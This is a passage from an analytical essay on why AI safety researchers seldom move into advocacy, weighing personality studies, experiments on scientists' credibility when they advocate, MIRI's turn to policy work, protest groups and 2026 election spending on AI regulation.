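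Big Five scores are a poor substitute for asking people about their interests. In "Meta-analyses of Big Six Interests and Big Five Personality Factors" (2002), Lisa Larson and colleagues combined studies that measured both. They found a correlation of 0.41 between extraversion and enterprising interests, and 0.28 between openness and investigative interests. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means that about 37% of people with below-average extraversion still have above-average enterprising interests. So even if AI safety were proven to have a shortage of extraverts, the field would still have many people who might like advocacy.

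Introverts may not be bad at persuasion either. For "Rethinking the Extraverted Sales Ideal" (2013), the psychologist Adam Grant studied 340 people who sold by telephone. Those near the middle of the extraversion scale brought in the most money. Strong extraverts did no better than strong introverts, likely because very outgoing people talk too much and listen too little. Grant also noted that earlier studies had found hardly any overall link between extraversion and sales.

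Lobbying differs from telephone sales because an advocate may need to maintain friendships with dozens of congressional aides for years. Extraverts might be better at that, or might tire of it more slowly. Still, Grant's results give little support to the idea that only extraverts can persuade people.

Green-Lowe's own advice suggests that much of the work can be learned. To avoid doing harm, Green-Lowe says, an advocate should stay calm, ask questions, listen and be polite. Green-Lowe found that about four hours of training per person was enough to stop well-meaning progressives from saying things that would put off Republicans, and expects new advocates to be useful after a few months and to improve mainly by practicing. If so, an introverted researcher could become a competent lobbyist, though perhaps not an outstanding one, but might still hate the job.

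### The missing comparison

Testing the temperament explanation would require giving AI safety researchers and advocates the same questionnaire, which nobody seems to have done. The existing surveys compare alignment researchers with Brazilians, and effective altruists with the public. These comparisons don't show whether researchers and advocates differ, because either group could be unusually extraverted overall and its advocates even more so.

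AE Studio has put its anonymized data and code online as *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can compare leaders of alignment organizations with other researchers. That comparison might show something about founders, but not much about lobbyists, because the survey was for people who do technical alignment research.

A new study should look for a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between advocates and researchers in extraversion or enterprising interests. With a gap that size in extraversion, a randomly chosen advocate would be more extraverted than a randomly chosen researcher about 61% of the time. A much smaller gap could hardly explain why researchers outnumber advocates by so much.

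For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *d* at 0.4, the study needs about 100 researchers and 100 advocates. Testing all five traits, with an adjustment for the extra chances of a false alarm, would require nearly 150 of each.

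Finding the advocates would be difficult, since Green-Lowe and McAleese each counted fewer than 80. Extra researchers can only partly make up for missing advocates.

| Advocates who respond | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 100 |
| 80 | About 130 |
| 60 | About 270 |
| 50 | About 2,600 |

If the study included fewer than 50 advocates, adding more researchers would not make the sample adequate. It would have to recruit in several countries and persuade most of the advocates it approached to take part. It should write to people directly, since a forum post mostly reaches people who like reading forums. It should also classify people by how they spent the previous month, because job titles are unreliable, and compare people of similar age and sex. Among applicants to MATS's research programs in 2024, for example, women were more interested than men in AI governance.

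Even a clear personality gap between researchers and advocates wouldn't prove that temperament decided their careers. Advocates may become more outgoing after a year of meetings, and fellowships that select for research skill may turn away sociable applicants who would have been happy in either job.

The study should therefore also test which jobs people would choose if the rewards were equal. Each person could choose between several pairs of hypothetical jobs, one in research and one in advocacy, with pay, contract length and respect from colleagues varied at random. They would also say which job they would enjoy more and which would do more good. Suppose 70% chose research when the terms were equal. If most of them expected to dislike the advocacy job but thought it would do more good, that would be strong evidence for temperament. If they expected to enjoy advocacy but thought research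 was more useful, that belief would explain their choice instead. If half of them switched when the advocacy job offered a longer contract, career security would matter more than either.

People may not take the jobs they say they would, so researchers would also need to follow some people over time. They could measure the personalities and interests of several hundred newcomers on an introductory course, such as BlueDot's, and find out three years later what work each was doing. The follow-up should include people who left AI safety, since some of the best potential advocates may be among them.

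## Whether advocacy costs researchers their credibility

A sociable researcher with a talent for lobbying may still avoid it for fear that people will stop trusting the research. The public might discount a scientist who takes sides, colleagues might think less of the scientist's work, and funders, AI companies and officials might stop returning calls. Any of these reactions can happen without the others. For example, a researcher who warns on television that AI could kill everyone might win over many viewers but lose an invitation to advise a minister.

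Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how the public reacts to advocacy by fictional climate scientists. Interviews and surveys give some idea of how colleagues react, but hardly anyone has studied funders or officials.

### What the public minds

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a fictional climate scientist's biography and one of his Facebook posts. According to a co-author's account in The Conversation, every post by the scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, promoted a recent interview, but the message varied between participants. Eos describes six levels of advocacy, from a fact about carbon dioxide to a call for specific measures.

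In a 2017 paper by Kotcher's team, participants found Wilson about as credible when he urged action on climate change, or lower emissions from coal plants, as when he described new evidence. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the drop was slight. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported the team's conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

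A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, though, and participants never saw the interview. Wilson was also an older white man, which fits the popular image of a scientist and may have given him more freedom to advocate than a female or nonwhite scientist would have.

The nuclear result suggests that the loss of credibility depends on what a scientist recommends. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,453 American adults, covering flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. The scientist either gave only information or also backed a policy, controversial or uncontroversial. The team later found errors in its data and published new figures in a 2019 correction. Compared with giving only information, backing a controversial policy lowered credibility for flu (a coefficient of −0.38), raised it for severe weather (0.26) and made almost no difference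 for climate change (−0.01). Backing an uncontroversial flu policy raised it (0.22). So which policy an AI researcher backs may affect their credibility more than whether they back one at all.

### Policies and parties

Scientists lose more credibility when they reveal their political allegiance. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists on a scale from 0 to 10. The profiles varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that marked the scientist as neutral or as a moderate or strong supporter of a party. The table shows how credible people found each scientist compared with the neutral one.

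| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. Journalists, whom advocates often need, reacted similarly. A group of 135, most of them liberals, rated a strong Republican 33% less credible than a neutral scientist and a strong Democrat 5% less, though the gap for the Democrat could be due to chance.

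The two teams probably reached different results because they tested different things. Kotcher's participants rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political, and none of the statements mentioned a party. Reading that a scientist wants cleaner coal plants reveals one opinion, whereas a partisan biography reveals which side the scientist is on and lets readers guess the scientist's views on abortion and immigration too.

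The studies also differed in design. Each of Kotcher's participants judged one post, while Alabrese and colleagues showed everyone five scientists in a row, which makes differences between them stand out. But a follow-up with one profile per person also found a penalty. Some people saw an economist who posted about economic theory, and others saw one who posted about research on how certain policies had harmed migrants' health. Republicans found the second economist 12% less credible than the first, while Democrats found the second 8.6% more credible, although neither profile named a party. Adding the words "proud patriot" to the biography raised the second economist's credibility among Republicans by about 5%.

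Avoiding party labels therefore protects researchers only partly. Once a subject is associated with one party, a scientist can lose the other party's trust just by publishing on it. So AI safety researchers have a stake in keeping AI from becoming partisan, and if it does, staying silent about policy won't protect them.

### Marches and arrests

Some AI safety groups hold protests, which may reduce trust more than a briefing or a newspaper article would. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this, in which each American participant read about one activist scientist and one who wasn't an activist.

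The first experiment, with 491 people, compared an activist scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with a scientist who gave public lectures and talked to the media. People thought the activist was slightly less competent (by 0.15 standard deviations) and slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with the two scientists about equally. The small loss may overstate the effect of attending a rally, because the activist also told readers that the research was closely aligned with "my personal passions and my politics", which may itself have lowered the ratings.

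The second experiment, with 636 people, featured a scientist arrested for helping to block a railroad. Participants rated this scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower than that of a colleague who only taught and did research, and rated the findings 0.54 lower in credibility. Their trust in the scientist's whole field was 0.25 lower. Left-leaning participants judged the scientist less harshly.

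Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to contradict this. They described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans and found that a scientist who took part was no less credible than one who only endorsed the protest, even when the protest broke the law. But they didn't compare either with a scientist who stayed out of it altogether. Endorsing the protest may already have reduced the scientist's credibility, so that joining it did little further harm. The scientist's support also didn't turn people against drilling or make them like the protesters more. An expert who joins a protest may therefore risk some credibility and gain very little influence.

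Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment involved an arrest, which goes beyond the lawful action critics of AI safety are asking for. Its results therefore have little bearing on a researcher who might testify to a committee, and the smaller losses in the first experiment are a better guide.

### AI experts

No experiment of this kind seems to have been published on AI experts, so the results may not carry over to them. People start with a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists, but a less partisan one. Walter, Ophir and colleagues used surveys of a national panel of American adults in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). In 2025 people rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists scored 3.62 in 2023. Across all the team's questions, liberals and conservatives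 differed by 1.32 points on climate science and 0.28 on AI.

AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, with an average of 2.33. A researcher who warns about AI would be agreeing with the public's main worry, and so could be more believable than one who says all is well. Or the public might distrust everyone who works on AI, including those who warn about it. Respondents rated AI scientists in general, so the survey can't show which is true. It was also done before AI became prominent in the 2026 elections, so the partisan gap may have grown.

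An event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some indication of how people respond to a very blunt message. It was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered them.

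The attendees had chosen to come, and they already worried far more than most people. The survey also measured whether they changed their minds, not whether they trusted the speakers. Still, the blunt message doesn't seem to have put off newcomers. The experts' reaction, which may come from only a handful of people, is a hint that colleagues can receive the same talk worse than the public does.

### How much scientists expect to lose

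Scientists overestimate how much public trust they lose by expressing their politics. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 of them how much people trusted scientists who kept their politics to themselves, then asked them to guess the figure for scientists who expressed theirs. On average they expected a loss of 30%, but the measured loss was 16.6%.

Even 16.6% is probably too high an estimate of the credibility most researchers would lose. It is close to a simple average of the four partisan profiles, and the strong Republican's larger loss raises that average. The moderate Democrat lost only 7%. Academics on Twitter tend to be moderately liberal, so a typical one who worries about losing 30% may be overestimating the loss about fourfold.

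The best evidence on whether such fears keep experts from acting comes from climate change. Fabian Dablander and colleagues emailed more than 250,000 academics in all fields, and 9,220 people from 115 countries answered the survey behind *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024). *How scientists can contribute to the social movements* reports that 58% were willing to engage in advocacy and 29% already did, compared with 47% and 23% for legal protest and 45% and 10% for civil disobedience. Fewer than 4% of those emailed replied, and people already involved in climate work were probably more likely to reply, so the true figures may all be lower.

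Dablander's team explains the gap in two steps, according to the University of Amsterdam's (2024) summary. Scientists first have to overcome mostly intellectual barriers to become willing to engage in advocacy. They may doubt that it works, feel little in common with activists, think they know too little, or fear for their credibility or other repercussions. Those who are willing then face mostly practical barriers, such as lacking time, skills or opportunities, or not knowing any group they could join.

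If AI safety researchers resemble the survey's respondents, fear for their reputation explains part of their reluctance. Telling them about Kotcher's results might make more of them willing, but many would still do nothing unless someone offered them training, paid time and an organization to join. AI safety has so far offered these mainly to people doing research. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and respondents may have understated their fear for their reputation because a lack of time is easier to admit.

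The survey's list of barriers also includes doubt that advocacy works. A scientist who stays in the laboratory for that reason is judging what is useful, which fits the rival explanation. So the survey supports both sides of the argument about AI safety, and it doesn't show which barrier matters most for any one person.

### Standing among colleagues

Scientists may worry more about losing credibility with colleagues than with the public. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) report in *Advocacy* on interviews from 2018 with 47 people in Britain and the United States, nearly all of them climate researchers. Some feared that advocacy would make people suspect their science of bias. They were most concerned about losing the trust of other scientists, who review their papers and therefore decide whether their work is sound. Others thought they had a duty to warn the public, or that speaking up defended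 science against people who misused it.

Kotcher, who spent four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy". But the scientists Alabrese and colleagues surveyed mostly thought it acceptable for scientists to give political opinions within their expertise, and believed their peers agreed. They expected such opinions to do a scientist's reputation slightly more good than harm, but disapproved of scientists who gave opinions outside their expertise.

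By that standard, an AI researcher who argues for safety tests on AI models should risk little credibility, but might lose respect by arguing about labor law or export controls. Many AI policies mix technical questions with legal and economic ones, so it is hard for researchers to stay within their expertise.

Support for slowing AI down is unlikely to shock other AI safety researchers, since most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey favored it. The wider community of AI researchers is less sympathetic. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers suggest that most aren't preoccupied with human extinction. They don't necessarily despise people who are, but a young researcher who hopes for a university job has some reason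 to worry about how a hiring committee drawn from that community would view public campaigning about the risk of extinction.

### Keeping a low profile in Washington

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) thinks groups worried about catastrophe gain nothing by posing as ordinary think tanks. If politicians believe the pose, they have no particular reason to call such a group in an AI emergency, because thousands of other policy experts in the city have better connections or credentials. If politicians see through it, they conclude that the group is dishonest and bad at deception.

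The argument leaves out a middle case, in which a group's low profile protects officials more than the group itself. An official may know what the group cares about and still be glad that its public documents are dull, because the official can cite them without having to defend a prediction of human extinction to a skeptical colleague.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urges people, especially those in AI policy, to say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often. Soares argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone teaches them to treat it as shameful, while one who treats it as an obvious and serious threat is more likely to get a serious hearing. Soares suspects that people mistake their own discomfort for evidence that a blunt statement would be badly received.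 Soares also thinks that talking about lesser worries instead can make listeners suspicious.

This fits the finding that scientists expect a larger penalty than they get. The finding is only indirect evidence, though, because the experiments varied what scientists said and did, not how confidently they described the danger. Some readers of the essay were unconvinced, including one who agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but thought it a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Another reader welcomed the advice and regretted having been too cautious in the past.

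CAIP's experience partly supports each side. It spoke openly about extinction and still got hundreds of meetings with congressional offices. The offices welcomed talk of audits but not of a pause. They seem to have objected to a particular policy more than to frankness about the danger, much as Kotcher's participants objected to nuclear power in particular.

The advice may also be easier to follow now than when Soares gave it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that people outside the AI companies increasingly took such warnings as a safety alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was about to brief other senators on AI's dangers.

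### The case for caution

People who keep quiet in public may have a lot of influence in private. An adviser who can phone the official drafting a rule may change it with one sentence, and a loud campaign could end that relationship. Experiments on the public are little help in judging this risk, because they report averages. Suppose 100 officials trust a researcher equally, and their average trust then falls by 7%. Each official might trust the researcher 7% less, which would hardly matter, or seven might stop trusting the researcher completely while the other 93 don't change their minds. If one of those seven chaired the committee that handles AI bills, the researcher would have lost most of the influence that access provided.

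One group's advocacy can also affect the credibility of others. Suppose ten AI safety groups deal with the same committee, and one issues a blunt warning that does 3 units of good for its campaign. If the warning makes the committee's staff warier of everyone in the field, and each of the other nine groups loses half a unit, it does 1.5 units of net harm, though the group that issued it may notice only the benefit. If each of the others loses a quarter of a unit, the warning does 0.75 units of net good.

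The argument for restraint therefore depends on how far distrust spreads. Thürmer and colleagues found that it spread to the scientist's whole field after an arrest, while Kotcher's team found no noticeable spread after most kinds of advocacy. Advocacy may even help other groups with funders, if outspoken groups make quieter ones look more reasonable, as militants did for moderate civil rights groups in the 1960s. None of this evidence comes from legislators, who know the groups personally and may be quicker than the public to lump them together.

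Funders can turn concern about public speech into a rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has paid for lobbying, stated its position in 2026. Manifund reports that the company running SFF's grant rounds doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. The company also won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In October SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one person over public statements that it called objectionable, disturbing and contrary to its values. The person had already received a grant from SFF through a faster process.

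So people can lose funding over what they say in public. But SFF objected to particular statements, and its rule is more about how people campaign than what they campaign for. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants speed limits on AI, which is a more radical demand than CAIP's call for audits. Refusing to fund calls to violence does not withhold money from lawful advocacy.

"Inflame" is harder to apply. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* does not object to the OpenAI chief executive's plea, after a week that included violence, to "de-escalate the rhetoric". But it points out that Altman and other heads of AI companies have spoken of AI in existential terms for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If a grantee said the same at a rally, one evaluator might consider it inflammatory and another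 an accurate summary of what the companies say. Applicants who don't know which evaluator they will get have a reason to avoid statements that anyone might consider inflammatory, and some will drop sensible campaigns as a result.

The fear that advocacy damages researchers' credibility with the public is thus clearly exaggerated, at least for those who argue for a reasonably popular policy and stay out of party politics. Losing credibility with colleagues is a more plausible risk, especially for someone who wants a career in mainstream computer science, but nobody has measured it well. The risk of losing access to officials is the hardest to dismiss, because a researcher may depend on only a few of them. A government adviser therefore has a better reason to stay silent than a researcher at an independent institute who has no contact with legislators.

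## Who moved into advocacy when conditions changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Within months, many researchers thought dangerous AI might be only a few years away, and politicians who had hardly heard of the subject were asking about human extinction. Large sums for political work came later, mostly in 2026. People who had stayed out of advocacy because of public indifference or a lack of money now had less reason to stay out. The years since 2023 are therefore a natural experiment, but a rough one because these conditions changed together.

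### A research institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented case of researchers turning to advocacy. From 2013 to 2020 it mainly did technical research on how to make very capable AI safe. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran it, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it spent the next two years looking for a better plan and turned to policy and public communication in 2023.

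The two-year gap suggests that MIRI's leaders needed some hope that politics could work, as well as a loss of faith in research, before they became advocates. They got that hope in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, wrote an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's leaders still thought a political solution was very unlikely, but more likely than any alternative.

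MIRI moved into communication and policy work before it knew how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would pay for that work (MIRI, 2024). It could go ahead because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. Then Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). So funders' preferences didn't keep MIRI in research, but a poorer institute with the same opinions might have had to wait until 2026 to make the same move.

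MIRI's total spending changed little, so its advocacy grew at the expense of technical research. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend around $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Most of that research is now on governance, including a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

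Some of MIRI's researchers became part-time advocates. By late 2025, Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers were holding most of MIRI's meetings with policymakers. Soares and Yudkowsky came from research, while Bourgon had been chief operating officer, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire two to eight more. The new jobs included a social media manager and someone to build a network of journalists and video-makers, neither of which requires a researcher.

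MIRI's most theoretical researchers did not move into advocacy. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of intelligent agents, would leave to continue as independent researchers. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus but decided against it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one member wrote that they had been out of a job for more than a month and had applied for grants and jobs but had no funding yet.

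Continuing research was clearly not the safe choice for that researcher. The case fits a love of the work, or a belief in its importance, better than a desire for career security. But the team didn't choose to leave, and nobody has said whether MIRI offered the team's members jobs in communications. A reader of the strategy update had wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do work that needed such different skills.

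One MIRI staff member dissented in the update itself. This person thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage, wanted more experimental work aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies, and doubted that regulation would make much progress within three years. People with the same employer and much the same evidence disagreed about what would work, which fits the rival explanation that people choose between research and advocacy by judging which will be more effective.

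### PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started the protest group PauseAI on a chat server in 2023. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Most of its early volunteers had never organized anything. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, had worked in deep learning for about ten years, partly in finance, and then spent two years building the group full-time without pay. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organization, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology. None of the three had been a professional campaigner or an AI safety researcher.

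PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, about what MIRI spent in an average month of 2025. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October. PauseAI has many volunteers and little money, which is some evidence that funding, rather than willingness, limits this kind of advocacy. Funders may still have had sound reasons to say no, since volunteers who are willing to march may not be able to persuade a minister.

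Few AI safety researchers seem to join protests. In February 2026, PauseAI helped organize what was then the largest AI safety protest, in London. It drew about 300 people, some of them brought by groups that worry about AI's present-day harms. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Elmore, who has tried to recruit people who understand the issue, attributes the often very small size of protests to temperament, saying these people "tend to not like protesting".

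The same article describes Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who switched to AI safety in 2021 and now works for a start-up called Hud Evals. Nguyen opposes an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, expecting it to be overwhelmed by passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem. Shyness presumably doesn't explain this objection, since Nguyen used to be an activist. Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, also came from environmental work, but concluded from it that campaigners should never let an industry set the terms.

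Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. ControlAI lobbies legislators for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. Encode came from youth activism. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while still in high school, to oppose the use of algorithms in California's bail system. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. Public figures on the two groups' staff and budgets are less complete than those for MIRI, so their growth is easier to judge by their activities.

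Encode's founder was a campaigner before AI safety became a popular cause. Miotti is the only one of these founders who might have been included in a survey of AI safety researchers before 2023. The groups mostly brought new people into advocacy and drew few away from research.

An older study suggests why convincing researchers that advocacy is needed may not be enough to make them take it up. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, with people who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism and knew more people who were going. A researcher whose friends are all researchers may agree that the field needs more campaigners but never become one, regardless of the pay or the risk to their reputation.

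### The 2026 midterms

Political funding for AI safety grew much larger in 2026 through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that wants stronger oversight of AI, is linked to one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. By the end of June it said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge in donations to anger at the AI industry's own super PACs.

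Fortune (2026) reported in June that committees it called "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million from the industry's side, and that AI companies were getting very little in return. In mid-October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the surge in pro-safety spending. By November 6, the pro-safety side had spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million.

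Those totals come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which also divides the pro-safety side into two groups. The Public First network worries about catastrophe and wants both parties to take up the issue. The "AI populists" care more about who controls AI, and want to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. This means that not all of the $44.4 million is spending by the AI safety field.

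| Group | Leaders | Known sources of money | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman | $40 million from Anthropic; its chief executive and researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Largely Democratic donors | All six targets lost |
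| Guardrails Alliance | Not prominent | AI-industry employees, unions of teachers and professors | All five targets lost |

The best-known leaders came from politics, as one would expect for election campaigns. AI researchers mostly took part by giving money. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. Donating lets researchers support advocacy without changing jobs or talking to strangers, so a survey of people's jobs would not show this support. Some donors may also have wanted to help Anthropic against its rivals. The largest known gift came from an AI company rather than the philanthropies that had funded AI safety research.

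The results make the pro-safety groups look more successful than they were. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and a prediction that every Republican would lose would have been right in eight of the nine Public First races in the table. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both spent against Senator Jon Husted, so the eleven wins between them were over ten people, nine Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez.

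Voters may also have been angry about something other than what worries AI safety researchers. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the same anger helped Democrats win Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war, and think it is unclear how much AI affected the results. Public First, by contrast, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

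Spending matters more than winning to the question of who moves into advocacy. Donors funded advocacy on a scale that would have seemed implausible when the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, and they gave most of the money to people with election experience.

### Leaving the AI companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a surge of public attention afterwards. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). On October 8 the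 deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

Coxon and Robinson gave up jobs that many people in AI safety would love to have, and criticized powerful employers as they left. Their resignations show that not everyone follows career interest, but not how common such exceptions are. If, for example, 300 people at these companies cared most about safety, two public resignations would represent less than 1% of them. The rest might be afraid, looking for other work, or convinced that they do more good where they are. Quiet resignations don't make the news, so this count would miss them.

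The financial risk of speaking out also varies. According to MIRI's newsletter, until 2024 people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI later said it would not enforce this rule. Former staff's silence in those years is therefore poor evidence that they were timid or content. However, an engineer who leaves with valuable shares can act on principle at less financial risk than someone on a three-month fellowship.

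People who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether to leave. That same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a wider argument among advocates over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Someone who believes in the second strategy has a reason besides salary to stay at Anthropic, although earning that salary also makes it easier to believe in the strategy.

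Bengio had comparatively little to lose because he was one of the most honored scientists in the field. If every safety researcher at OpenAI followed the advice and joined a nonprofit laboratory, the company would lose staff, but the number of advocates wouldn't change because they would all still be doing research.

### More advocacy, but perhaps not a larger share

Advocacy has grown since 2023, but research has grown quickly too. Jason Green-Lowe counted 202 researchers and 56 advocates in the United States. If the number of researchers tripled while the number of advocates doubled, there would be 56 more advocates, but their share of the combined staff would fall from 22% to 16%.

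The growth can also happen inside research organizations, where a count that labels each organization as either research or advocacy would miss it. FAR.AI, a research institute founded in 2022, had grown to more than 20 staff when it advertised for someone to lead two communications specialists, with a planned budget of over $1 million a year. The job, advertised as *Head of Communications*, includes dealing directly with government decision-makers.

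A rough calculation shows how much the shift of money into advocacy depends on election spending. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that direct advocacy got $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety in 2025, or 2.5%. Coefficient Giving's growth alone would raise the total to about $1.45 billion in 2026. The table adds different amounts of advocacy spending to that total, with and without the $44.4 million of pro-safety election spending.

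| Advocacy in 2026, apart from elections | Share without election money | Share with election money |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, as in 2025 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| $40 million | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| $80 million | 5.3% | 8.0% |

If ordinary advocacy had doubled, its share would hardly have risen. Including the election money would raise the share in every row, but part of that money came from populist groups outside AI safety, and much of it will not recur until 2028. The calculation also mixes multi-year grant commitments with money already spent. It leaves out the growth of other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and including that growth would lower all the shares. Advocacy's share of funding probably rose in 2026, but it is unknown whether the increase will last. Nobody has comparable staff counts from before and after.

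### Why newcomers took most of the jobs

People from politics took the jobs in the midterms, largely as the temperament explanation predicts, and the newcomers to PauseAI and Encode fit it loosely. But an unbiased field would also hire a former congressman over a mathematician to run an election campaign. The pattern suggests that most researchers stayed in research because of their tastes and skills rather than fear or money. It supports this only moderately, because it doesn't distinguish people who dislike advocacy from those who sensibly leave it to others who are better at it.

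Judgment better explains why MIRI's leaders moved into advocacy. They moved when they saw an opening, before they knew whether anyone would fund the work, and reorganized their own institute to do it. This evidence is fairly strong for them but weaker for everyone else, since few researchers are as pessimistic as Soares and Yudkowsky and few institutes have two years of funding in reserve. But GPT-4 made MIRI's leaders expect less time for research in the same months that it made the public more willing to listen, so they might have moved for either reason.

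A public statement from 2023 gives some support to the idea that fear for their reputations kept researchers out of advocacy. Around the time Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, began to speak publicly about the danger, hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They didn't need to be paid to sign it. However, signing alongside famous colleagues took little effort and carried little risk, and most of the scientists went back to their research.

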